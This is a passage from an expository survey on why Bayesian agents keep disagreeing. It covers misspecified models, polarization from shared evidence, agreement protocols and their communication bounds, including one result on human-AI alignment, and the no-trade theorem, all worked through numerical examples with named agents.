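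Even with polynomial tails, the disagreement is small if the agents' expectations are close. If they expect 0.74 and 0.76 instead of 0.7 and 0.9, and the share is 0.74, the factor rises from 9 to 625 and Jonas ends at 0.998. The gaps in the earlier example are large because Iris and Jonas conclude that the studies are worthless whenever the frequency falls outside a narrow band, even if it misses by only 0.02.

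### Agreement that lasts for a while

Even those two agents would agree for a long time. If exactly 74 per cent of the studies are positive, both give the subsidy a probability above 0.99 after 100 studies and still do after 1,000. A thousand studies are too few to distinguish 0.74 from 0.76, so Jonas sees nothing wrong. After 10,000 studies his probability has fallen to about 0.88, and after 20,000 it is back at 0.67.

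Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a period of near agreement can last arbitrarily long if the uncertainty is small enough. It can also be short. In one case they plot, expected disagreement starts to grow rapidly after about 30 observations, even though the agents know the probabilities to the third decimal place. The period is shorter when the agents expect very different frequencies, because it then takes fewer observations to tell the frequencies apart. A common prior may therefore be a good approximation for agents with moderate shared experience but a poor one for agents with a great deal of it.

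### Should agents doubt what the evidence means?

These results assume full support, which means that each agent gives every long-run frequency a positive density, both if the subsidy works and if it fails. The standard model allows only two frequencies, and it produces odd forecasts when the actual frequency is neither. Suppose an agent is certain that the share of positive studies will be 0.75 if the subsidy works and 0.25 if it fails, and 600 of the first 1,000 studies are positive. The agent's odds that the subsidy works have grown by a factor of 3^200. The agent now gives the next study a 0.75 chance of being positive, and will keep doing so however long the share remains at 0.6, because it attributes the whole discrepancy to chance.

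Acemoglu and colleagues argue that sensible people start to question their assumptions in such cases. An inspector who finds radioactive residue at three sites in a country may infer that it has a secret weapons programme, but an inspector who finds residue in every building will suspect the instrument.

Full support also has a drawback, because it requires Iris to allow that positive studies may be more common when the subsidy fails than when it works. Acemoglu and colleagues showed in their 2006 working paper that if both agents are instead certain that a study is more likely to be right than wrong, they are also certain that they will learn the truth and agree, even if they don't know how reliable the studies are. Certainty about the direction of the evidence seems reasonable for a thermometer, but it is harder to defend when the source may be biased or when journals prefer positive results.

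Agreement is still not guaranteed if we replace certainty with the weaker assumption that a higher share of positives never lowers either agent's probability that the subsidy works. The 2016 paper constructs small doubts that satisfy this assumption and still leave each agent with a substantial probability of lasting disagreement, though that probability is no longer close to one.

Agents can also end up disagreeing because they are certain of different things. Suppose Iris is sure that at least 75 per cent of studies will be positive if the subsidy works and at most 25 per cent if it fails. Jonas agrees about a working subsidy but is sure that at most 0.1 per cent of studies will be positive if it fails. If the share of positives settles at 20 per cent, Iris becomes certain that the subsidy fails, while Jonas becomes certain that it works, because he considers that share less improbable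 with an expected rate of 75 per cent than with one of 0.1 per cent. In the version that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, this outcome becomes possible once an agent is certain that false positives are rarer than about 1.2 per cent.

### Settling on the least wrong model

Jonas's mistake in that last case is that his model is misspecified. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions an agent's posterior concentrates on a particular set of models even when none of the models the agent considers is true. When there are finitely many models and the observations are independent, it concentrates on the models with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger families of models.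 *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) describes Berk's theorem as central to economists' work on learning.

Two agents with different lists of models can therefore settle on different answers. Cleo, from the opening example, considers only two models, in which A's chance is 0.7 or 0.4. Kira watches the same rounds but considers only 0.5 and 0.8. The true chance is 0.6.

| Model | Considered by | Relative entropy from the truth |
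|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Cleo | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | Kira | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | Cleo | 0.023 |
| 0.8 | Kira | 0.105 |

After 60 As in 100 rounds, Cleo is almost certain of 0.7, while Kira's odds are about 4,700 to 1 in favour of 0.5. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and further rounds make them surer. If they pooled their lists, both would eventually settle on 0.5, which is also wrong. They would get there slowly, since the odds against 0.7 would be only about 12 to 1 after 600 As in 1,000 rounds.

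Berk also found that the posterior may never converge when several models are equally good. Suppose the true chance of A is 0.5 and an agent considers only 0.4 and 0.6. Each A multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each B divides them by 1.5, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk with no drift. The agent will alternate forever between being almost certain of 0.6 and almost certain of 0.4.

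Agents can do better here by updating less than Bayes' rule prescribes. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) studies an agent who moves only a fraction of the way from the current belief to the Bayesian posterior, with the fraction shrinking as observations accumulate. If it shrinks at a suitable rate, the agent's forecasts approach those of the best mixture of the models on the list. Under this rule Cleo would end with a weight of 2/3 on 0.7 and Kira with a weight of 1/3 on 0.8, so both would correctly forecast 0.6. They would still not know that A has a fixed chance of 0.6, but they would no longer disagree about the next round. The rule works because the truth lies between the models on each list. Agents whose models all err in the same direction would gain nothing from mixing them.

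### How the same evidence can push two people apart

In all these cases, beliefs stay apart or settle in different places, but the same evidence might also drive them further apart, making a believer more confident and a sceptic more doubtful. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed research on whether it deters murder. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Many psychologists took this as a sign that people bend evidence to fit what they already believe.

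There is good reason to be suspicious of the result. If two people disagree only about whether a proposition is true, and agree on how probable the evidence is in either case, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by the same likelihood ratio, so their beliefs move in the same direction. Sandeep Baliga, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proved a general version in 2013. According to *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025), their theorem means that shared evidence about a single ordered quantity cannot shift one Bayesian's whole distribution upwards and another's downwards.

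The argument fails when the meaning of the evidence depends on a second question. *Apparent Bias* (Benoît and Dubra, 2019) illustrates this with the death penalty, where the second question is why places adopt it. Suppose that if the penalty deters murder, it turns one in ten expected rises in the murder rate into a fall. Without deterrence, the rate would rise in 80 per cent of places if they adopt the penalty because murder is rising, but in only 10 per cent if they adopt it for unrelated political reasons.

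A study now looks at two places with the death penalty and finds that the murder rate rose in one and fell in the other. The probability of this result is:

| | Penalty deters | Penalty does not deter |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted because murder is rising | 0.403 | 0.320 |
| Adopted for political reasons | 0.164 | 0.180 |

A fall in murder in one case out of two favours deterrence if murder was rising anyway, because it is better than expected, but counts against deterrence if adoption was political, because it is then worse than expected. Lara and Milo both initially give deterrence a 50 per cent chance, but Lara gives the rising-murder explanation a 17.1 per cent chance and Milo gives it 1.3 per cent. After the study, Lara gives deterrence a 50.1 per cent chance and Milo gives it 47.9. After a second study with the same mixed result, she is at 53.0 per cent and he is at 46.2.

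This explains how two people can polarize, but in the experiments believers as a group moved one way and sceptics the other. Benoît and Dubra attribute the group pattern to how people read earlier evidence. People who start the experiment believing in deterrence tend to have background views that made earlier mixed findings look favourable, so new findings of the same kind look favourable to them too. In the example, the second study raises the belief of everyone who was above 48.5 per cent and lowers that of everyone below. The theory also predicts that if the new evidence depends on a different background question from the old, some people will move up and others down, but the direction will be unrelated to where they started.

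Some experiments fit this account. Scott Plous had people read about a false alarm that briefly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces. Supporters of nuclear deterrence became more confident that it was safe, and opponents became less confident. People moved towards thinking deterrence safe if they gave more weight to the safeguards having worked, and away from it if they gave more weight to the breakdown. Another team, led by Arthur Miller, found polarization over the death penalty but not over affirmative action, where they suspected that the arguments were less familiar to their subjects. Benoît and Dubra warn against reading too much into these results, since the experiments weren't designed to test their theory. Polarization is also less firmly established than its reputation suggests. Several experiments found it when people reported how their own views had changed, but not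 when researchers compared answers given before and after the evidence.

In Benoît and Dubra's model everyone shares a prior, and beliefs eventually converge. Danenberg shows that polarization can also be permanent, and on every issue at once. Two voters are each unsure whether a liberal or a conservative policy is right on the economy, and likewise on immigration. Their priors are:

| | Liberal on both | Liberal on the economy only | Liberal on immigration only | Conservative on both |
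|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning voter | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Right-leaning voter | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

They then learn that the right answer is the same on both issues, but not which answer it is. Ruling out the two middle columns raises the left-leaning voter's probability for the liberal policy on each issue from 5/8 to 3/4, and lowers the right-leaning voter's from 3/8 to 1/4. If all future evidence shows only that the two issues have the same right answer, these probabilities never change. Danenberg proves that with two issues and two positions on each, only this kind of evidence can permanently polarize Bayesians on both.

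This kind of polarization has limits. Both voters now give twice as much probability as before to "liberal on both" and to "conservative on both", so they have moved in the same direction on each combination while moving apart on each issue. Danenberg proves that no single piece of evidence can shift one Bayesian's beliefs towards the liberal end and another's towards the conservative end in a sense strong enough to cover all such combinations. If polls found that kind of divergence, it would be much harder to explain without bias. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the philosopher David Freeborn's models of linked beliefs, in which agents can polarize on some questions while their overall probability distributions grow closer.

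Other recent models start from the agent's distrust of the source. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), an agent thinks that a result may come from the experiment it claims to describe or from some other process. If the other process is a fair coin toss and the experiment is symmetric, two conflicting results favour neither hypothesis. They can support a prior view only if the agent thinks the conflicting pair is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Distrust alone is therefore not enough, and the effect also depends on what the agent expects an unreliable source to report.

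### When polarization is a sign of bias

In *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (2009), Bullock concludes from models of Bayesian learning that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. According to Benoît and Dubra, one of his results is that two unbiased people can polarize while estimating a quantity that changes over time. He thinks most partisans are not Bayesians, but finds their reactions to new information surprisingly close to what Bayes' rule would produce.

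This seems right about divergence taken alone, but there are other ways to look for bias. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that a Bayesian's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. By this rule, a politically neutral student who knows that a liberal university will probably make him more liberal should already have moved in that direction. People who can foresee which way their views will drift, and whose views then drift that way, are not updating as standard Bayesians. Dorst has argued elsewhere that such drift can still be rational, but defending it means giving up part of the standard theory.

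The earlier examples pass this test. Iris expects the gap between her and Jonas to grow, but she sees about a 1/3 chance that she will end up nearly certain the subsidy works and a 2/3 chance that she will be nearly certain it fails, so her expected final probability equals her current 1/3. Lara's probability rises to 53.0 per cent after a second mixed study, but it would have dropped to about 48.9 per cent if the murder rate had fallen in both places. Two falls would suggest that adoption was political, and if it was, the first study counts against deterrence.

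An experimenter who wants to detect bias therefore needs to know what subjects would have concluded from other results, and what they believe about the background question. Benoît and Dubra suggest that more direct evidence on a disputed issue is often less useful for settling the dispute than evidence on the background question, which determines how people read the direct evidence. For Lara and Milo, that would be a history of why each place adopted the death penalty, and for Iris and Jonas it would be a check of the studies' methods against cases where the answer is already known.

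## Learning from what other agents say and do

Iris and Jonas read the same studies, but people more often see different evidence and learn about each other's only from stated opinions and choices. An opinion depends on its holder's prior as well as on the evidence, so a listener has to work out how much each contributed.

### Exchanging probabilities

Suppose Cleo and Dan both think the chance of A in each round is either 0.7 or 0.4, and both start at even odds. Each privately watches four rounds. Cleo sees three As and a B, which multiplies her odds on 0.7 by 1.75³ × 0.5, or about 2.68, so she announces a probability of 0.73 that the chance is 0.7. Dan has seen one A and three Bs, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.22. He knows that Cleo started at even odds, so he can infer from her announcement that her likelihood ratio is 2.68. He multiplies it by his own to get odds of 0.59, and announces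 a probability of 0.37. Cleo can work out Dan's likelihood ratio from his announcement, and she moves to 0.37 too. Anyone who had started at even odds and seen all eight rounds would hold the same probability.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two agents with a common prior and finitely many possible observations always reach the same posterior if they keep announcing their probabilities and updating. But for any number n, there is a case in which the agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps before they agree.

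For example, a wheel numbered 1 to 9 has stopped at 2. Nora learns only that the number is from 1 to 3 (she could also have learned 4–6 or 7–9). Omar learns that it is from 1 to 4 (he could also have learned 5–8, or exactly 9). They want to know the probability that the number is 1, 5 or 9.

| Announcement | Numbers it rules out |
|---|---|
| Nora: 1/3 | none |
| Omar: 1/4 | 9 |
| Nora: 1/3 | 7, 8 |
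| Omar: 1/4 | 5, 6 |
| Nora: 1/3 | 4 |
| Omar: 1/3 | none |

Nora's second announcement is informative because she might have changed her mind. After 9 was ruled out, she would have said 0 if her range had been 7–9.

Agents who agree may still not have combined their evidence. If Cleo sees how one fair coin landed and Dan sees how another landed, each will always give 1/2 as the probability that the coins match, although together they know the answer. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for almost every prior, a single exchange of probabilities leads the agents to the probability they would have reached by sharing their evidence directly.

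### When the priors differ

Now suppose that Dan starts at 9 to 1 against 0.7, as he did originally, and that Cleo knows this. She announces 0.73 as before. Dan multiplies his prior odds by both likelihood ratios, gets odds of 0.065, and announces 0.06. Cleo can still recover the evidence by dividing out his prior:

likelihood ratio of the evidence = posterior odds / prior odds = 0.065 / (1/9) ≈ 0.59

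This is the ratio for all eight rounds, so she again moves to 0.37. They stop at 0.37 and 0.06 because neither has anything left to learn from the other. Rajiv Sethi and Muhamet Yildiz found the same pattern in a 2012 model of deliberation, where nobody updates after the first round of announcements.

The method fails if Dan doesn't know Cleo's prior. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that she started at even odds or at 12.25 to 1 in favour of 0.7. An announcement of 0.73 could come from even odds and three As, or from 12.25 to 1 and only one A. He should multiply his odds by 2.68 in the first case and by 0.22 in the second. Averaged over the two possible starts, the probability of the announcement is 0.244 if the chance of A is 0.7 and 0.250 if it is 0.4. Dan therefore learns almost nothing from it, even though Cleo's evidence is as good as before.

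A more extreme opinion can be easier to interpret. If Cleo announces 0.97, Dan knows that she can't have started at even odds, since four As would have taken her only to 0.90. He can then divide out the odds of 12.25 and use her evidence. But this works only because he had considered that prior. A listener who hadn't might conclude that she had seen more rounds than she admitted, or that she had miscalculated.

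### Agents who consider different variables

An opinion can also be hard to interpret because the speaker thinks different facts matter. In *Learning under Diverse World Views*, Mailath and Samuelson (2020) describe a world with too many variables for anyone to consider, so each agent selects some and ignores the rest. They call this selection the agent's model, using the word more narrowly than when it means a probability distribution over everything. To predict a share price, for example, a fundamentalist looks at the firm's debts and sales, a chartist at past prices, and an astrologer at the zodiac.

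The agents in this model have a common prior and never misjudge a frequency. An agent's probability for an event, given the values of the variables she has selected, is the event's true frequency in cases with those values. All agents therefore give the event the same probability before they observe anything. After observing, they all announce their probabilities at the same time, update, and announce again. Each agent uses the others' announcements only to infer the values of variables she has selected.

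One of their examples can be treated as a project that succeeds when at least two of four conditions hold. Conditions 1 and 2 tend to occur together, as do 3 and 4. Paula considers all four, observes that conditions 2 and 3 hold, and announces that success is certain. Quentin considers only conditions 3 and 4. He observes that condition 4 fails, so he gives success a probability of 7/16. From Paula's announcement he infers that condition 3 holds, and he raises the probability to 5/8. He could also infer that condition 2 holds, but he thinks it is irrelevant, so he stays at 5/8 even though Paula is right that success is certain.

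Averaging the agents' opinions doesn't always help. In another example, the fundamentalist sees whether profits are rising and the chartist sees whether the price has been rising. The four combinations are equally likely.

| Profits | Past price | Fundamentalist | Chartist | Using both variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falling | falling | 1/2 | 9/16 | 7/8 |
| falling | rising | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
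| rising | falling | 9/16 | 9/16 | 1/4 |
| rising | rising | 9/16 | 1/2 | 7/8 |

Neither agent updates, because each learns from the other only about a variable it considers irrelevant. The correct probability always lies outside the range of their opinions, so no average of the two can equal it. But someone who treated both variables as relevant could work out their values from the two announcements and get the correct probability.

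Giving one agent more information can make another agent's forecasts worse. In an example by Mailath and Samuelson, the first agent learns a useful variable from the second agent's announcement and finds the correct probability in four of eight states. If the second agent also observes another variable that she considers relevant, the first agent can no longer learn the useful one from her announcement and gets the probability wrong in all eight states.

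Disagreement between these agents has limits. One never ends up certain that the event will happen while another is certain that it won't, because an agent becomes certain only when the event always, or never, occurs given what she knows. Two agents agree completely if each one's selection includes everything that either has observed. They come close to agreement if their selections share a large enough core, however strange the other variables they include, because only a limited number of variables can matter much to any one event. In a large group with widely scattered information, the average opinion also comes close to the truth if enough members consider enough of the important variables and the announcements reveal the relevant information. These members outweigh the others in the average but don't persuade them.

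The model's weak point is that its agents never question their selections. Quentin could see from his endless record that projects always succeed when Paula is certain, but he ignores this. Mailath and Samuelson reply that real people have finite records and infinitely many variables they could check, so they must select some to make sense of the data. They cite work by Raffaella Giacomini, Vasiliki Skreta and Javier Turén on 75 professional forecasters of US inflation between 2007 and 2014. The forecasters appeared to update roughly by Bayes' rule but with different models. They mostly kept those models and continued to disagree, except in crisis years.

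### Learning from choices

People often see what others do without hearing what they think. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) studies a large population in which each person receives one private signal about an unknown state, such as the quality of a new product. In each later period, everyone meets someone at random and sees that person's choice, which depends on both taste and beliefs about quality. People all eventually learn the quality if they know how tastes vary in the population, but if they are even slightly wrong about tastes, they may all become certain of one particular quality, whatever the true quality is.

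In a simplified example, quality lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and people buy if they think it exceeds their own fussiness, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If everyone thinks the quality is 0.8, 80 per cent buy. But people believe fussiness is slightly more concentrated around 0.3 than it really is, so they expect 81 per cent to buy at that quality. When they see only 80 per cent buying, they conclude the quality is about 0.79. Sales then fall to 79 per cent, which is again lower than they expected, so their estimate falls further. The decline stops at 0.3, the only point where expected and actual sales are equal. If the true quality were 0.2, estimates would rise to 0.3 in the same way.

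In general, if F(x) is the share of people who buy when everyone believes the quality is x, and F̂(x) is the share people expect, a lasting belief x must satisfy F̂(x) = F(x). The true quality does not appear in this equation because people's private signals count for less as they see more choices, and those choices depend on the quality only through beliefs. Frick and colleagues call this decoupling. If the two functions cross at several points, people may end up with different beliefs for different ranges of quality, but they still can't distinguish qualities within a range.

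By contrast, if a lone observer, as in Berk's case, slightly misunderstands signals that keep coming from the world, the final belief is only slightly wrong. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser found similar robustness in a range of social-learning models. Frick and colleagues attribute this robustness to an assumption that rules out decoupling. The fragility result therefore applies best where people have little continuing contact with the facts. Someone who could test the product every month, for example, could correct the drift.

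Whether people learn the truth also depends on the number of possible states. If the number is finite, they learn it as long as their error about tastes is below some threshold, which shrinks towards zero as the states become more finely divided. Frick and colleagues suggest that a central bank or consumer agency may therefore do better to release vague information, because it gives people fewer possibilities to distinguish.

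People may also be unsure whether their information is useful. *Learning about Informativeness* (Huang, 2024) models investors who decide one after another whether an investment is good. Each sees the earlier decisions and a private signal. All the signals come from the same source, which may be pure noise. An outside evaluator sees only the decisions and wants to know whether the source is informative. Investors always act as if the source is informative, because they initially think the investment is equally likely to be good or bad and lose nothing by following a useless signal.

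If the source is informative, the investors eventually settle on the right decision. The evaluator can recognise a useless source only if it prevents them from settling. Suppose informative signals have a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on +1 for a good investment and −1 for a bad one, while useless signals are centred on 0. If the useless signals have a variance above 1, some will always be extreme enough to make an investor break with the consensus, and the endless reversals show the evaluator that the source is useless. If their variance is below 1, reversals eventually stop whether or not the source is informative, and the evaluator may never learn which it is. In that case, investors with an informative source still reach the right decision, but without becoming sure that it is right.

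### How long agreement takes

The 1982 theorem guarantees that a conversation will end in agreement, but not how soon. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson showed that two agents with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much they know, to bring their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For estimates within 0.1 of each other with 90 per cent probability, 1,000 messages are enough.

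The proof tracks the average square of the latest estimate over all the cases the prior allows. When Dan hears Cleo's estimate, his new estimate equals hers plus a correction based on his own information. The correction averages zero for any given estimate of hers, so the average square rises by the average squared correction. As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by at least δε². Since the average square can't exceed 1, there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

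The same reasoning has another consequence, which Aaronson credits to Hanson. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers by 2050 a 5 per cent chance, and Alice replies that she gives them 90 per cent. Alice should then expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, which few people expect when they argue. Aaronson's agents have a common prior, and each knows what the other would have observed in every possible state. They also need a great deal of computing power. Aaronson gives a way to simulate the conversation with limited resources, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and that expression equals a billion for the values above.

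In *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), two parties, such as a doctor and a diagnostic program, discuss a new case each day until their forecasts are within ε of each other, and then they see the outcome. They need neither a common prior nor Bayesian reasoning, but each party's forecasts must be calibrated given the other's last message. For instance, on the days when the program forecasts 0.6 just after the doctor forecasts 0.8, the outcomes must average 0.6. Quentin would fail this test because the project always succeeds when he says 5/8 after Paula says 1.

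Over enough days, calibrated parties agree within 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the days, which matches Aaronson's bound. The limits for other versions are:

| What the parties exchange | Limit on rounds |
|---|---|
| Forecasts of one number | 1/(δε²) |
| Forecasts of d numbers | d/(δε²) |
| Recommended actions | 1/(δε) |
| Forecasts of one number, among n parties | 2n/(δε²) |

When the parties recommend actions to each other, they stop once each considers the other's recommendation at most ε worse than its own. If ε and δ are both 0.1, this takes at most 100 rounds, regardless of the number of possible outcomes.

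This approach replaces the common prior with a record of outcomes. If Cleo and Dan judged thousands of devices, half of which had a 0.7 chance of A, her forecasts would be right on average and his would be too low. To become calibrated, he would have to stop forecasting as if the odds were 9 to 1 against. A single device provides no such record, and for one-off conversations Collina and colleagues again assume Bayesians who share a correct prior.

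Calibrated parties end up with more accurate forecasts than either started with, but they may not use all their information. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) adds conditions under which they do. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows that agreement between Bayesians brings accuracy if their information satisfies the rectangle substitutes condition, which roughly means that each agent's information is less useful to someone who already has the other's. The two coins violate this condition because each is useless without the other. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), agents instead name the action they think best until they agree. This can take arbitrarily long even in problems that need little communication, and the value of the agreed action can fall exponentially with the amount of communication a problem needs.

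Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how long people and AI systems would need to agree on what the systems should do. A later version, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents who start with different priors and must agree about M objectives, each depending on which of D states is true. It gives an upper limit on the number of messages of order

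MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

It also proves that in some problems any procedure needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. Nayebi concludes that developers should seek consensus on a short list of objectives instead of trying to encode all human values.

The first term of the upper limit covers the communication needed to build a common prior. The agents exchange estimates, which narrow down the states each considers possible, until a single prior could account for everyone's current beliefs. They then adopt that prior and continue as Aaronson's agents do. This can be slow because the term grows with D, which is about a billion if a state consists of thirty yes-or-no facts. Aaronson's bound does not depend on D.

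The procedure also assumes that everyone knows what each agent would have observed in every state, and that the agents are willing to replace their own priors with the common one. It is hard to see how it could work for Ana and Ben. They have no private information, so their announcements can't rule out any states. No single prior gives A a chance of both 0.7 and 0.4, so at least one of them would have to give up their prior for a reason other than evidence.

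## Why agents with different beliefs trade

Ana and Ben can bet on A even though neither can persuade the other. If Ana backs A at even money with one unit at stake, she expects to gain 0.4 and Ben expects to gain 0.2. Their different priors are enough to explain the bet. Different information is a much weaker explanation for trade than it looks, although much of the trading on financial markets seems to happen because one trader has heard something the other hasn't.

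### Why a willing counterparty is bad news

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, start from a grain trader who gets a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season, and ask whether she should use it to speculate. One of their examples can be retold as a bet on the harvest. Omar will pay Nora one unit if the harvest is good, and she will pay him one unit if it is poor. An inspector has graded the crop from 1 to 5. Nora and Omar have the same prior:

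| Grade | Good harvest | Poor harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Nora learns only whether the grade is 1–2, 3–4 or 5. Omar learns only whether it is 1, 2–3 or 4–5. The grade is 3. Nora knows that it is 3 or 4, so she gives a good harvest a probability of 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. Omar knows that it is 2 or 3, and he gives a poor harvest a probability of 2/3, so both like the bet. Even if Nora considers why Omar is willing to bet, she learns nothing about the grade, because on his own information he would like the bet at both grade 3 and grade 4.

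That reasoning is incomplete. If the grade were 1, Omar would know it and refuse. So if Nora hears 1–2 and Omar is still willing, the grade must be 2, where a poor harvest is three times as likely as a good one, and she should refuse. She should also refuse at grade 5. Omar can work this out, so if he hears 4–5 and Nora is willing, he can infer that the grade is 4, which is bad for him, and he should refuse too. That leaves only grade 3, where the two harvests are equally likely. Nora, who has heard 3–4, can now infer from Omar's willingness that the bet is worth nothing to her. If she dislikes risk even slightly, she will decline, and so will he.

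The general result is the no-trade theorem. Suppose that traders are averse to risk, that their holdings are Pareto optimal before any private information arrives, and that they agree on how probable each piece of information would be given each possible harvest. If it is then common knowledge that a trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, nobody gains from it. Because the initial holdings are Pareto optimal, traders have no other reason to trade, such as insurance, so anyone who wants to trade must hope to profit at someone else's expense. Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke about refusing to join any club that would accept him.

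The proof resembles Aumann's. Suppose it were common knowledge that everyone accepted a trade, and one trader strictly preferred it. The states in which this is common knowledge make up whole cells of each trader's information, and in each of those cells the trader expects no loss. Before anyone learned anything, the traders could therefore have signed a contract to make the trade in exactly those states. Each would have expected at least to break even and one would have expected to gain, which contradicts the assumption that the starting point was Pareto optimal. The argument holds even if the contract depends on the private information as well as the harvest, because risk-averse traders who agree on how the information relates to the harvest would rather have the average payment for each harvest than a side bet on the information.

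The theorem doesn't require a common prior. Nora may think a good harvest far more likely than Omar does, as long as they agree on what each grade would indicate. They will trade on that difference when the market first opens, but private information that arrives later gives them no reason to trade again. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* describes a wider family of such theorems, including versions by David Kreps and Jean Tirole for traders who are indifferent to risk.

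In Milgrom and Stokey's model, the grain price can still jump to reflect everything the traders know between them, even if nobody trades. Each trader can then ignore their own report, because the price change has made it redundant. Milgrom and Stokey found this troubling because it leaves unclear why anyone would pay for information, or how information reaches the price if nobody trades on it.

Yet people trade on a huge scale. Some trade because they need cash, and some because they don't ask why the other side is willing to trade. *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Beker and Espino, 2007) quotes the economists Harrison Hong and Jeremy Stein, who think that needs for cash and routine portfolio rebalancing are far too small to explain tens of trillions of dollars of trade. Hong and Stein propose differences in priors as the explanation.

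### A gap between priors is a bet

A common prior rules out bets of this kind. When there are finitely many states, the converse also holds, so if agents lack a common prior, there is some bet for which it is common knowledge in every state that they all expect to gain. *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) traces the history of the result. Morris proved a version in his 1991 thesis, which led to *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (1994). Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle had implicitly shown much the same in 1990. Yossi Feinberg found the result independently and published it in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors* (2000).

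*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives a geometric proof. With two states, a belief is a point on a line from 0 to 1. Ana puts the probability of A at 0.7 and Ben puts it at 0.4, so any price between those points separates their beliefs. At a price of 0.5, Ana will buy an asset that pays one unit if A occurs, and Ben will sell it to her.

When agents have private information, each has a set of possible priors instead of a single one. In the earlier example, Cleo knows whether it is raining, and Dan's probability for rain is either 0.4 or 0.5. There are four states, one for each combination of the weather and Dan's probability, so a distribution over them is a point in a tetrahedron with one state at each corner. Cleo's beliefs when she sees rain and her beliefs when she sees dry weather are two such points. Any prior she could have held before looking is a mixture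 of the two, so her possible priors form the line segment between them. Dan's possible priors form another segment. The two segments do not touch, so no single prior could have produced both agents' beliefs.

A plane can always pass between two segments that do not touch, and this plane represents a bet. Any asset has an expected payment at each point of the tetrahedron, and the points with the same expected payment form a plane. For the asset that Cleo sold to Dan in that example, the expected payment is 0.11 all along her segment and 0.12 all along his. At a price of 0.115, the plane where the expected payment equals the price lies between the two segments.

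Samet's proof covers any number of agents, which matters because each pair in a group can have a common prior while the group has none. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors. Rosa can see whether it is behind door 1, and if it isn't, she thinks door 2 twice as likely as door 3. Sam can see behind door 2, and otherwise thinks door 3 twice as likely as door 1. Tess can see behind door 3, and otherwise thinks door 1 twice as likely as door 2. No two of them can find a bet that both are always known to like, but all three will accept this one:

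| Prize behind | Rosa gets | Sam gets | Tess gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1 | −4 | 3 |
| Door 2 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Door 3 | −4 | 3 | 1 |

Rosa gets 1 if she sees the prize. If she doesn't, she expects to get 2/3 × 3 − 1/3 × 4 = 2/3. Sam and Tess are in the same position, so all three expect to gain wherever the prize is.

The equivalence depends on the kind of bet. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In Samet's bets, everyone always expects to gain, while in Morris's, nobody ever expects to lose and someone sometimes expects to gain. Suppose Dan is certain that it is dry and Cleo can look outside. They have a common prior, which gives rain zero probability. But Dan would give Cleo an asset that pays her if it rains, since he expects it to cost him nothing, and she gains if it does. A common prior rules out one-sided bets like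 this only if it gives positive probability to everything that any agent might come to believe.

With infinitely many states, having a common prior is not always equivalent to the absence of Samet's bets, as an example from Feinberg shows. Hellman and Pintér show that Morris's version carries over better, but it may no longer be a statement about a common prior. They construct two cases in which the two agents have the same set of common priors, yet a one-sided bet exists in only one of the cases. No prior or set of priors can then express whether the agents' beliefs are consistent, and Hellman and Pintér prefer to speak of consistent beliefs rather than a common prior.

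The asset Cleo sold to Dan would be hard to write into a contract, because its payout depended on Dan's own probability. A plain bet on rain would fail because Cleo knows the weather and would take only the winning side. Morris shows that when agents can bet only on outcomes, and not on each other's beliefs, the absence of trade implies something weaker than a common prior.

Agents who disagree don't always want to bet. Suppose Ana accepts only bets that look good at every probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8, and Ben accepts only bets that look good at every probability from 0.3 to 0.6. Because their ranges overlap, no price for a bet on A is acceptable to both.

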